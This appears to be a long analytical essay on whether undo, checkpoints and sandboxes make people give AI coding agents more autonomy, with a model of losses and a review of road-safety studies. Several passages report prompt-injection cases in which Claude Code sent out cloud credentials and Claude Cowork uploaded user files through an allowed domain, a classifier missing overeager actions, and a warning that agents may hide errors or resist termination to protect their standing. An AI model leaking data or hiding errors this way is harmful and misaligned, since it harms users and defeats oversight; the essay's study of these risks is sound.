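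The argument needs another premise to show that people will become more careless about the irreversible steps themselves. The simplest is the model's assumption that one setting covers both reversible and irreversible steps. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists a switch for removing prompts in each of five widely used coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. *The Coding Agent Autonomy Curve* (2026) argues against using one switch for all of an agent's actions, because their costs span at least seven orders of magnitude, from reading a file to sending a new program out to a fleet of machines. It compares a single switch to setting the same speed limit for a parking lot and a freeway. No psychological theory is needed to explain why a user who flips such a switch because she trusts her checkpoints also loses the prompts about emails and payments.

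The premise about habit is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and do not easily switch to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. After approving two hundred file edits, the programmer might approve an email to every customer just as automatically. But the long run of prompts creates this habit, so checkpoints may weaken it if they let her skip those prompts. They would strengthen it only if she kept the prompts but stopped reading them because she could always rewind.

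A user could also misjudge which actions are protected and so see no reason to take extra care with an irreversible step. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did not always notice their own lapses at the time. One said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Users whose checkpoints work most of the time get few such shocks.

Developers can make the same mistake when they decide which actions count as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi had trouble grading agents' tools, which suggests that these decisions are hard. If a developer wrongly labels a tool as reversible, a cutoff tied to reversibility will be too low for actions that can't be undone.

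So the claim about irreversible steps is believable when an agent has a single switch or when people misunderstand the protection, but it has little support for well-informed users with separate controls.

### A lasting mark for every rollback

To counteract the moral hazard, Bhatia and Neuman propose that a rollback should leave a permanent mark on the agent that caused the failure, even when it restores everything perfectly. Whenever a compensating action runs, that agent would lose some of its reputation score, which other systems would consult before trusting it again. In 2005, Neuman and several colleagues described a system that treated parties as more suspicious if they presented bad credentials or probed its defences. That system was designed to detect adversaries, whereas the new penalty would also apply to cooperative agents that make mistakes.

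They compare the mark to the near-miss records that aviation safety programmes keep to make the next near miss less likely. This is a good argument for keeping a record, because without one, an agent that needs a rollback on every fifth task could look as reliable as one that almost never does. But recording a near miss is different from penalising someone for it. People who expect a penalty have a reason not to report the near miss, and then nobody learns from it.

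Agents and their developers would have a similar reason to avoid rollbacks. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide to working with coding agents, says that teams put up with bad intermediate states when recovery takes too much effort. A reputation penalty would discourage recovery further. It would also count some good work as failure, such as when an agent uses checkpoints to try three layouts for a checkout page, keeps the best and undoes the other two. And if only compensating actions trigger the penalty, an agent that undoes a mistaken charge will lose reputation, while one that leaks a customer list may not, because no compensating action exists for the leak. To avoid favouring the agents that do the worst damage, the penalty would need to cover irreversible failures too, and weight them more heavily.

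It is also unclear whom the penalty would influence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent "faces no real consequences" for breaking an organisation's rules. A lower score might keep the agent from getting further work, which would protect other people, but it would not deter the agent as a fine deters a person. An agent that could learn to protect its score would pose a different problem, because it might learn to hide errors that should be rolled back. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) warns that any mechanism that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives the agent something to lose if it is terminated, and that a capable enough agent may learn to protect it. The paper's design therefore never relies on an agent's reports about itself.

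The developer who chose the cutoff might escape the penalty by releasing the same agent under a new name with a clean record, unless the system tracked such resets. Bhatia and Neuman say in one passage that the penalty should also reach the authority that issued the agent's token, but that authority need not be the developer. In one of their examples, the letting agency's agent causes the failure, but the user's personal agent issued the token for the remedy, so a penalty on the issuer could punish the victim's side. They leave open who would be legally responsible for carrying out that remedy.

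Reminding people to be careful probably wouldn't work any better. In *Caveat promptor* (2025), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein argues that reminders after an incident don't improve reliability, because engineers still have to trade thoroughness against speed. Reminders wouldn't work on developers either as long as a low cutoff makes their product more attractive and other people bear the harm. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* reports that where a rule falls in the AI supply chain may matter as much as how strict it is. Making developers pay for harm from actions that their agents took without asking would put the cost on the people who set the cutoff. They could still lower it for a file edit that is easy to reverse, but they would have a reason to keep it high for a payment.

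## The view that more autonomy is the purpose of undo

Many of the people who build protective features see extra autonomy as the reason to build them, while Bhatia and Neuman see it as a side effect of easy recovery that developers should guard against. The builders think people should delegate more once mistakes are easy to reverse, and that the benefit is the extra work that gets done. By this reasoning, a user who still approved every file edit after getting a reliable undo would waste most of its value.

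### From undo buttons to checkpoints

This view is older than AI agents. A list of software design rules first drawn up in 1985 includes making actions easy to reverse. *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, 2016) explains that users who know they can undo an error are less anxious and more willing to explore unfamiliar options, such as a menu command they have never tried. This is risk compensation, because users take more risk when they feel protected, but it is also what the designer hoped for.

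The rule works best when the user can see what happened. In a word processor, she sees the result of each step at once and can reverse it if she doesn't like it. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight doesn't see the results of its several hundred actions until the next morning, and she can't reverse a mistake she doesn't notice. Besides undo, Shneiderman tells designers to make serious errors impossible where they can, and he allows a few exceptions to consistent design, including a required confirmation before deleting.

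Companies that sell agents promote checkpoints in much the same terms. When Anthropic launched checkpoints, it said they "let you pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks", and that together with features such as subagents they let users confidently delegate broad jobs. Some users had wanted checkpoints for that purpose. *Make AI More Accurate, or Make Mistakes Cheaper*, an essay from June 2026, cites a GitHub feature request in which a user argued that easy rollback would let people give Claude more ambitious tasks.

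Replit, whose agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions, goes further. According to the same essay, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, argues that coding agents will make mistakes and must therefore run on infrastructure where every operation is reversible. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* compares checkpoints to save points in a video game and promises "fearless experimentation". The essay points out that many of Replit's customers can't read code, so they could never have checked the agent's changes line by line. Rollback can't make these customers review code less carefully, but it can still lead them to ask for larger apps or connect real customers' data. They are also probably the users least able to tell what a rollback leaves out, such as the database, which Replit doesn't roll back by default.

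Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, makes the same argument for sandboxes and virtual machines. It divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic thinks safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. Refusing to use agents also means giving up more as they become able to do the work of a person or a team. The company therefore favors capping the damage and then letting the agent work. "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight," it writes, and it offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended.

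A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. It now calls that access routine and says it makes its developers more productive. Like the drivers Peltzman described, the company accepted more exposure as its safeguards improved. But it did so deliberately, and it would bear much of the loss if an internal service went down. It is hard to say how much of the change came from containment, because the models also improved and the work they could do became more valuable. The company did not extend access everywhere. It judged the possible damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great for a release in April 2026.

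These statements come from companies with products to sell. They are good evidence of what developers want protective features to do, but weak evidence of how users actually use them.

### Checking the result instead of the plan

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early technical version of the argument in *GoEX*. They distinguish between checking an action before it runs and checking its outcome afterwards, which they call "post-facto validation". They argue that checking the outcome is often much easier, because people find it hard to tell what code will do by reading it. They compare it to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They concede that checking the process might be better for an audit report.

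If people check an AI model's actions only afterwards, some bad ones will already have happened. GoEX, a runtime that carries out the actions a model proposes, has two ways to limit the harm. The first is undo. When the model calls an online service, GoEX looks up a matching undo call in a table. If there is none, the model writes one, and GoEX records whether the call worked. The designers admit that this guarantees nothing, and describe their approach as letting the model be wrong at most once. A developer who needs a guarantee can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the model to the calls it lists.

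GoEX lets the user choose between two kinds of undo for databases. In the first, the model writes a reverse operation, which GoEX tests on a small imitation of the database in a container. In the second, GoEX holds all the changes in a transaction, and the database does not make them permanent until the user commits them. The transaction reliably restores the earlier state but is slower, and other users may have to wait for it to finish.

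The second way is "damage confinement", for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. GoEX gives the agent credentials only for the service that the user's request mentions. A user might accept the risk that a pizza goes to the wrong address without giving the agent access to her bank account.

A single mistake is tolerable in a calendar entry but much less so in a large payment. One of the paper's examples of undo is deleting a Slack message sent by mistake, but deletion doesn't help if somebody has already read it. Patil and colleagues warn that an agent's errors may surface only after more work has been built on them. They describe a prototype and do not test how well people check outcomes.

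Software can check for damage immediately to avoid late discovery. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, STRATUS, in which an undo agent keeps a stack of actions and a severity score determines whether to keep or reverse each group. A file system designed for agents also reports changes immediately, but leaves the agent to judge them.

### A file system that waits for the user

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, which builds undo into the file system, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. The researchers surveyed 290 reports of agents misusing files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell from a command what it will do. YoloFS therefore lets the command run and then shows what it did.

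YoloFS sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and shows it to the agent in place of the original. The original stays as it was until the user commits or discards the changes. This works for any command the agent runs through YoloFS, including the shell commands that Claude Code's checkpoints miss.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned attempt in its log, so the user can still review it. Taking a snapshot only adds a marker to this log, and file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

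Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS controls access to files in advance. Each file or folder has one of five rules: allow, ask, read-only, ask before writing, or deny. A folder's rule applies to everything in it unless a more specific rule overrides it. If a routine build command runs a malicious script that tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user whether to allow access to the key. That is a much clearer question than whether to allow a build. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The agent can't change the rules, approve its own requests or commit its own changes.

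The researchers tested this with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one program meant to tidy the code's layout also deleted documentation. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task, by inspecting the program and asking the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including the deletion of a source folder after a script had copied it elsewhere. The real files were safe in all 11 tasks because nobody had committed anything yet.

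OpenAI's Codex asked the user for approval in all 11 tasks, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command. The request showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user could easily have approved it.

A second test measured how often the agent needed the user during 112 simple file operations. The figures are averages over all the tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed correctly | User actions needed per task |
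| :-- | --: | --: |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS reduced approvals for Claude Code mostly inside the project folder, where it needed none and ordinary Claude Code needed 0.8 per task. Outside the folder, YoloFS needed 0.9 and ordinary Claude Code needed 1.1. Codex needed the user just as rarely as YoloFS did because its sandbox lets commands write to the project freely, but those writes take effect immediately. YoloFS therefore offers about the same autonomy as Codex with more protection, and more autonomy than ordinary Claude Code.

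In these tests, a program played the user, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" whenever it could. The count also leaves out the final review before committing, which the whole design depends on. In the three tasks where the agent accepted the damage, a person would have had to spot something the model treated as normal. She could probably do that in a 20-line project, but after a night of restructuring she might skim a list of 400 changed files and commit them all. The tests don't measure how often that would happen.

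Zhong and colleagues leave databases and online services to other tools, but they think the same approach could work there. A tool would show the agent's effects, make them reversible, and ask before allowing any that can't be undone.

### Setting autonomy action by action

Suppose the developer with the mail-order site wants to add a loyalty scheme. The agent has to change about forty files, add a points column to the customer table and fill it in from old orders. It also has to email 3,000 customers about the scheme and refund 25 customers the old code overcharged. She gives each part of the job its own limits.

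The agent edits staged files without permission prompts, and in the morning she reads the changes and commits or discards them.

The agent tests the database migration, a change to the table's layout and contents, on a copy. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit's apps, describes how its software creates a "branch" of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, without copying all the data. Anything written to the branch stays out of the live database. The agent runs its migration script on the branch, finds that 60 old orders have no customer attached, corrects the script and tries again on a fresh branch. In the morning, the developer takes a snapshot of the live database and runs the finished script on it. She doesn't replace the live database with the branch, because that would erase the night's orders. The branch contains real addresses, so she also restricts the agent's network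 access while it works there.

The emails and refunds wait for approval. The agent can write the email and list the refunds, but it has no password for the mail service and no payment key. She reads one message and checks the list of recipients and 25 refund amounts. A separate program then sends the emails and makes the payments.

The agent may take several hundred actions overnight, but she has only four decisions to make in the morning. She has given it a lot of autonomy over files and almost none over money.

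*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the same idea to banks and similar firms, with twelve classes of action. It treats drafts as fully reversible and internal case notes as reversible, but payments and regulatory filings as irreversible. It puts creating subagents and giving credentials to another agent in a separate class, "amplifying", which is sensible because an agent that can't make payments might otherwise pass the job to one that can.

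Whether an action can be undone doesn't settle who should approve it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on the tool and the difficulty of rollback, and approval as a separate choice by the system's designers. An email to the developer's own test account can't be unsent, but there is little reason to require her approval. A wrong price on the live site takes seconds to correct but could cost a day's profit before then. Waghmare and Sufi similarly say that their classes of reversibility do not replace a judgement of how severe the harm could be. Knowing what recovery would involve also helps. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before an action runs and shows them to the person deciding whether to approve it.

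### What separate settings change in the model

In the earlier model, with one setting for everything and *e* = 1, the checkpoint increased the user's tasks from 100 to 250 and the loss outside its scope from $200 to $500. With separate approvals for emails and payments, how much that loss rises depends on how many mistakes she stops.

Let *x* be the share of the outside loss that her approvals prevent. The loss per task is then $2 inside the scope and $2 × (1 − *x*) outside it. With *e* = 1, she runs 1,000 / (4 − 2*x*) tasks, so

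total outside loss = $1,000 × (1 − *x*) / (2 − *x*).

This leaves out the time that approvals take, which would reduce the number of tasks somewhat. If *x* is 0, the outside loss is $500, as before. It returns to the original $200 when *x* is 75%, and by then she is running 400 tasks a month, four times as many as before the checkpoint existed, with no more expected harm outside the scope. If real approvals worked that well, the added autonomy would be little cause for worry.

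But 75% is hard to reach, because the approvals have to cover the right actions and she has to catch the mistakes when she sees them. If the approvals cover the actions behind 90% of the outside loss and she stops 80% of that loss, *x* is 72% and the outside loss is $219, slightly more than at the start. If they cover the actions behind only half of the outside loss and she still stops 80% of that, *x* is 40% and the outside loss is $375.

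Separate settings may also reduce approval prompts less than their supporters hope. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older Claude model and counted how often their system would have required approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In the 29 attacks that they could trace to a specific harmful action, their system flagged that action every time, while the simple rule flagged it in 18. That advantage depended on treating any web page the agent fetched as a possible leak.

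They also simulated saving a private copy of each file before the agent added to it, so that those additions no longer needed approval. This removed only one approval across the 1,209 harmless runs, because the recordings contained just 59 additions to files and most did not qualify. YoloFS avoided far more approvals because its tests consisted entirely of file operations. Undo can therefore allow a lot more autonomy for an agent that restructures code, but very little for one that mostly makes bookings and payments.

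### Wrong labels and stray credentials

The main objection to setting autonomy action by action is that it fails when actions are mislabelled, as a cutoff tied to reversibility does. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called MCP, which lets a tool's maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found that the two differed for 118. For 20 tools, relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the labels required, and for 41 it would have added one that they didn't. Because the labels are drafts, the comparison doesn't show whether the hints or the labels were right.

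Some of the mistakes they describe are easy to make. An AI assistant suggested the most harmless class for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. When they drafted their own label for a Git commit, they assumed that a simple reset would reverse it, but they found in an experiment that a reset does not fully restore a merge that was still in progress.

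Even correct labels help only if the agent has no other way to perform the action. If the developer's payment key is in a settings file that the agent can read, the agent can charge a card with a shell command, without using the payment tool that needs approval. An agent can also leak credentials through actions that look harmless. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

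In another case, an outside party showed Anthropic that a malicious file could make Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The attacker's account was on Anthropic's own service, and Cowork's sandbox allowed traffic to that service because Cowork needs it to function. Cowork was also allowed to read the files. Waghmare and Sufi's system applies its strictest class to sending data once the agent has read some, but it makes an exception when every destination is on an approved list, so it could have missed this case.

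Supporters of containment reply that software outside the model can enforce the important limits. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions, and it recommends relying first on boundaries that don't depend on a model's judgement. An agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox, whether the attempt comes from an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. Cowork keeps the user's passwords in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session. After the upload problem, Anthropic added a proxy that rejects requests to its service without that token.

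This answers the problem of credentials well. In the loyalty-scheme example, a wrongly labelled shell command can't issue a refund, because the payment key is in a program that the agent can't reach. It answers the problem of labels less well, because software reliably enforces even a wrong rule. For example, Anthropic had approved its own address as a destination without accounting for everything the service behind it could do. Anthropic also notes that the standard isolation tools worked, while the proxy it had built itself failed.

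Waghmare and Sufi put unknown tools in the strictest class by default, so that a missing label leads to an unnecessary prompt instead of damage. Too many of those prompts would bring back approval fatigue, and the user would catch a smaller share of mistakes. The developer may also get tired of waiting and paste the payment key into the project so that the refunds can go out overnight, which would put her back to a single setting for files and money.

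## The view that the effect is small and the warning can do harm

Some researchers in injury prevention and public health think that risk compensation is usually small, and that warnings about it give officials and companies an excuse to hold back equipment that works. They wrote about cars, helmets and masks, not AI agents, so this section applies their argument to agents by analogy.

### Railway signals and shelter

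The dispute is older than the car. In the nineteenth century, opponents of new railway equipment argued that it would make staff careless. They said that block signals, which keep a train out of a stretch of track until the train ahead has left it, would make engine drivers reckless because the drivers would come to rely on them completely. British companies long gave drivers no shelter from wind and rain on the similar grounds that a comfortable man might fall asleep. Many drivers drank to bear the cold, and the companies then had to check that they were sober.

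Captain Tyler, who headed the Board of Trade's railway inspectors, answered the argument in his reports for 1872 and 1873. He allowed that men might trust the equipment too much, but wrote that experience had shown that working without it was much riskier. He said the most serious mistakes mostly came from men who lacked the equipment and had become used to danger. As these men took risks more often to get through the day's work, they thought less about the risks and it became harder to make them follow rules.

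If Tyler was right, a lack of protection can itself make people careless. A user without a sandbox who approves hundreds of commands she can't evaluate will usually see nothing go wrong, and after a few months she may hardly notice the risk.

Tyler had no controlled comparison, and companies that bought good signals may have been better run in other ways. Figures for places where two railway lines crossed have the same weakness. American railways generally required trains to stop before such a crossing but relied on drivers to do so, and had 104 collisions there from 1873 to 1878. British railways used machinery that made it impossible to open both lines at once, and had nine such accidents from 1870 to 1878. These figures don't include the number of crossings or trains in each country.

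### The modern critics

Barry Pless, an emeritus professor of pediatrics and epidemiology at McGill University, wrote *Risk Compensation: Revisited and Rebutted* (2016) more than 20 years after a public debate with Wilde. His main evidence is that deaths from injuries have fallen for decades in most of the world. If people always returned to a target level of risk, deaths could have fallen only because whole populations lowered their targets, and nobody has explained why they would.

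Pless also complains that supporters of the theory explain away contrary results. When deaths from one cause fall, they can say the risk has moved elsewhere, for example that motorcyclists saved by a helmet law might take up skydiving. He thinks safe habits are more likely to reinforce each other. Opponents of helmet laws use the theory as a smokescreen, and policymakers use it to avoid hard decisions. If every safety measure cancelled its own benefit, there would be little point in looking for better ones.

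O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, had already rejected Wilde's claim that road-safety research validated his theory.

Falling deaths are good evidence against Wilde but much weaker evidence against Peltzman's basic theory. The distinction between partial and complete compensation matters because if drivers gave up a third of the benefit of every new safety measure, deaths would still fall each time. Better medical care could also reduce deaths, regardless of how people drive. Pless treats risk compensation and risk homeostasis as one idea, and he says he doesn't see why the distinction matters to the debate. He also misquoted an opposing study, Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment, and apologised for this in his *Correction* (2016).

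Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, concede more, accepting that individuals compensate all the time, as when a cyclist wears a helmet to ride fast. But they would judge a public measure by the average outcome across the population, such as the number of injuries and deaths after a helmet law. They say compensation may weaken the benefit, but probably not enough to leave the population worse off.

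Mantzari and colleagues were responding to warnings like one from the World Health Organization, which said early in the pandemic that wearing medical masks unnecessarily could create a false sense of security and lead people to neglect hand washing. They found no support for this in six trials, although none was designed to test for risk compensation. They concluded that the concept of risk compensation threatened public health more than the behaviour did, because it delayed useful measures. However, they don't estimate how long such warnings delayed the use of masks or how many infections followed. They therefore describe a plausible way for harm to occur without measuring its size, which is what they criticise others for doing.

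They also point out that one protective habit may have no effect on another if each has a different cue. For example, a sign at a station entrance reminds people to wear a mask, and a dispenser reminds them to clean their hands. By analogy, a permission prompt that appears whenever an agent tries to send money is its own cue, so a checkpoint for files needn't change how carefully the user answers it.

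### The argument applied to checkpoints

Suppose a company has built a checkpoint feature and a manager wants to withhold it because users will respond by giving agents more autonomy. The critics would first ask how much more. In the earlier model, the manager's reasoning applies to any value of *e* above zero, so it can't show whether total losses will fall or rise.

They would then point out that a partial offset still leaves a gain. The checkpoint in the model reduces the expected loss per task from $10 to $4, so a user who doubles her number of tasks still loses less in total than before, and she breaks even at 2.5 times as many. This margin shrinks when the checkpoint covers less of the risk. If it did not cover $5 of the original $10 and removed three-quarters of the rest, the loss per task would fall only to $6.25, and she would break even at 1.6 times as many tasks.

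Finally, holding back the checkpoint gives up a known saving to avoid a harm that may not happen. A user who carried on with 100 tasks would lose $600 more each month than she needed to. The manager can still make a rough estimate of the possible harm. Kacelnik and Kacelnik (2021), in *Behavioral risk compensation and the efficacy of nonpharmacological interventions*, offer a quantitative model for quickly assessing pandemic measures, which governments had adopted without the usual evidence.

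For a very simple version, suppose *e* is either 0.5 or 1.5. At 0.5, the checkpoint reduces the user's total loss by $368 a month, and at 1.5, it increases it by $581. Holding it back reduces the expected loss only if the probability of the stronger response is above

368 / (368 + 581) ≈ 39%.

That is a lot of confidence in an effect nobody has measured in agents. The calculation also leaves out the value of the extra work and counts a dollar lost by a customer the same as a dollar lost by the user.

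Protection usually has a drawback, but it can be small. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that its sandbox with rollback slowed an agent by 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. The paper calls the cost of recovering a ruined production database "essentially infinite" by comparison. That is an exaggeration for a firm with a recent backup, but the delay is still minor. Over 500 operations it adds up to 15 minutes, which would not matter to the developer with the mail-order site, who would be asleep.

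Bhatia and Neuman make a moral hazard argument about recovery but don't propose withholding it, so the critics' complaint applies only to people who use that argument as a reason to delay undo.

### What would the user have done without it?

A checkpoint's effect should be judged against the number of tasks the user would now be running without it. Suppose she ran 100 tasks a month before she had the checkpoint and runs 250 a month one year later, and her total loss in the model is $1,000 both times. Comparing the two totals would make it seem that the checkpoint achieved nothing, but she may be running more tasks partly because AI models improved or because she tired of permission prompts.

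| Tasks she would run without the checkpoint | Total loss without it | Effect of the checkpoint on total loss | Effect on loss outside its scope |
| --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 100 | $1,000 | none | $300 more |
| 180 | $1,800 | $800 less | $140 more |
| 250 | $2,500 | $1,500 less | none |

If she would have reached 250 tasks anyway, removing the checkpoint would cost her $1,500 a month and protect nobody. The blogger who turned off permission prompts despite fearing the agent would delete everything seems to be this kind of user.

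Protected delegation should also be compared with the human oversight a product would otherwise have, which may be poor or absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, and that people who supervise AI systems tend to trust them too much. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop agents, seven of 35 participants had limited autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions. Some of the others had different safeguards, and 14 had added checks that the agent completed its tasks correctly. But removing the sandbox from a product that has no approval steps would not give it an attentive reviewer.

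Some customers, though, wouldn't delegate at all without these features. A bank might keep agents out of its systems until it has reliable rollback. Adding rollback would then be responsible for all the harm the agents did that rollback couldn't undo, as well as for all their useful work. Vendors such as Snowflake and Anthropic present recovery or containment as making more autonomy acceptable. If they are right about some customers, they can't also defend these features by saying that those customers would have delegated just as much without them.

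### Why agents are a harder case than helmets

An agent user can increase her exposure much more easily than a cyclist can. Suppose a helmet reduced a cyclist's expected harm per hour by 60%, the same reduction as the checkpoint's. A commuter who cycles for an hour a day would have to cycle for two and a half hours to cancel the benefit. The developer could more than cancel it by running three agents instead of one. If compensation has been small in other activities partly because people couldn't easily do much more of them, that finding won't apply to agents.

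More autonomy can also make each task riskier. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that the space of possible failures "expands exponentially" as people grant AI systems more autonomy, which makes it harder to identify every harmful behaviour. That claim is about how many things could go wrong, not how much damage they would do. But if wider access raised the loss per task from $4 to $8 even with the checkpoint, the user would break even at only 1.25 times her old number of tasks.

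Developers also get a larger and quicker reward for taking more risk than mask wearers or cyclists do. Someone in a mask saves a few seconds by not washing her hands. A cyclist who rides faster arrives a few minutes earlier, and a near miss may scare her into slowing down. A developer who turns off permission prompts can save hours on the first night, while the mistakes she lets through may not come to light for weeks. In Hedlund's terms, she has a strong motive to compensate, so evidence that mask wearers kept washing their hands is a poor guide to what she will do. Claude Code's sandbox panel also offers to remove most prompts for sandboxed commands, and a bicycle helmet comes with no comparable offer.

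Agents also differ from cycling in who bears the losses. A cyclist who rides recklessly is likely to hurt herself, which gives her a reason to be careful. With agents, customers may bear the losses outside the checkpoint's scope, and in the model these can rise even when total losses fall. The checkpoint then passes Mantzari and colleagues' test of average outcomes even though customers are worse off. To detect this harm, the test would need to count customers' losses separately.

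These differences make a large response more likely, but they are a poor reason to withhold a checkpoint and a better reason to keep some limits on autonomy when introducing one. The developer would lose a lot by working without file checkpoints, while reading one email and a list of refunds before they go out takes her a few minutes. Withholding the checkpoint should require showing that users will respond very strongly, and dropping the payment prompts because the files have checkpoints should require showing that unapproved payments are safe.

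The Old Colony railroad near Boston made a similar mistake when it installed automatic signals on part of its track but, to save money, left out a switch near Wollaston where it expected little danger. Careless handling of that switch led to an accident that killed and injured people and cost the company more than $300,000. Even if the signals elsewhere had made the crew less careful, connecting the switch would have been a better remedy than removing the signals.

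Pless complained that hardly anyone had tested risk compensation with randomised trials in real life. Software companies could run such trials more easily than most. A company could give all its users the same backups, so that nobody lost protection, but show the rewind menu prominently to a random half of them and compare how much autonomy each group gave its agents. This would measure the effect of noticing a checkpoint, though the trial would probably be too small to detect a change in rare harms such as a leaked customer list.

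## What studies of cars, helmets and medicine have found

Very few studies of risk compensation are randomised trials. Most compare deaths before and after a new law or device, so their results depend on what the researcher assumes would have happened otherwise. Better studies compare similar people with and without the protection, or observe behaviour instead of counting deaths. Findings range from no change in behaviour to enough added risk-taking to cancel the whole safety benefit.

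### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. As Vrolix explains, he fitted an equation relating deaths before the safety rules to income, alcohol, young drivers, speed, the cost of an accident and a time trend, then used it to project the later death rate without the rules. The actual rate was about the same as the projection. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, and accidents that only damaged property became more common.

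This method depends on an accurate projection. Suppose that without the rules there would have been 25 deaths per 100,000 people, and that the rules reduced this to 22. If the equation wrongly projected 22 deaths without the rules, they would seem to have had no effect, even though they had prevented 12% of deaths.

His critics thought he had made this kind of mistake. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations, when reconstructed, were unstable and therefore useless for prediction. It adds that he chose some variables arbitrarily, left out important ones, and drew conclusions about young drivers that didn't match their accidents. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, called his conclusions unwarranted. The model had failed to predict death rates even for the years before the rules.

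Other economists re-estimated the effect and found much less compensation. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no compensation. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) extended the data to 1981 and allowed for the weight of cars, the share of trucks and the kinds of road people used. It found some compensation, but the engineering benefits were much larger. The rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths was far smaller than the number of lives saved inside cars.

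The results still depend heavily on the data. Garbacz later found offsetting in both New Zealand and the United States. In New Zealand, the estimated effect of seat-belt use on all road deaths was about half its effect on deaths inside cars. In the American study, which used 1987 data, belt laws had no clear effect on total deaths but were associated with more deaths outside cars.

*Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to separate the effect of safety regulations from that of vehicle type and age. Robertson estimated that the regulations had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. The regulated vehicles also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account implies that they should have had more.

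Peltzman's claim of a complete offset has therefore held up badly. His monograph of the same year also made a more modest claim, that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. Most later tests support the modest claim, according to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, but they mostly used totals for whole countries, states or cities, which can't show whether the drivers who gained the protection were the ones who took more risks.

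### Seat belts

Lund and Zador (1984) directly observed drivers in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia before and after Newfoundland enforced a seat-belt law. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland but hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. The researchers measured how fast people drove, how closely they followed other cars, whether they stopped at amber lights and how small a gap they accepted when turning left. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways.

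This study uses driving in Nova Scotia to show what driving would have been like without the law, which Peltzman had to calculate. It can't rule out changes that the researchers didn't measure, such as driving when tired or drunk, but it is strong evidence against a large response in ordinary driving.

Experiments on whether seat belts make people drive faster have had mixed results. In a Dutch study, people who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster on a motorway when researchers made them wear one. They were still driving faster in a follow-up, and they also followed other cars more closely. In a go-cart experiment, people who started without a belt drove faster after putting one on. But a test-track study found no consistent change in speed when drivers put belts on or took them off. Science Serving Society concludes from the evidence as a whole that changes in driver behaviour cancelled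 at most about a tenth of the expected benefit of belts, and may have added to it.

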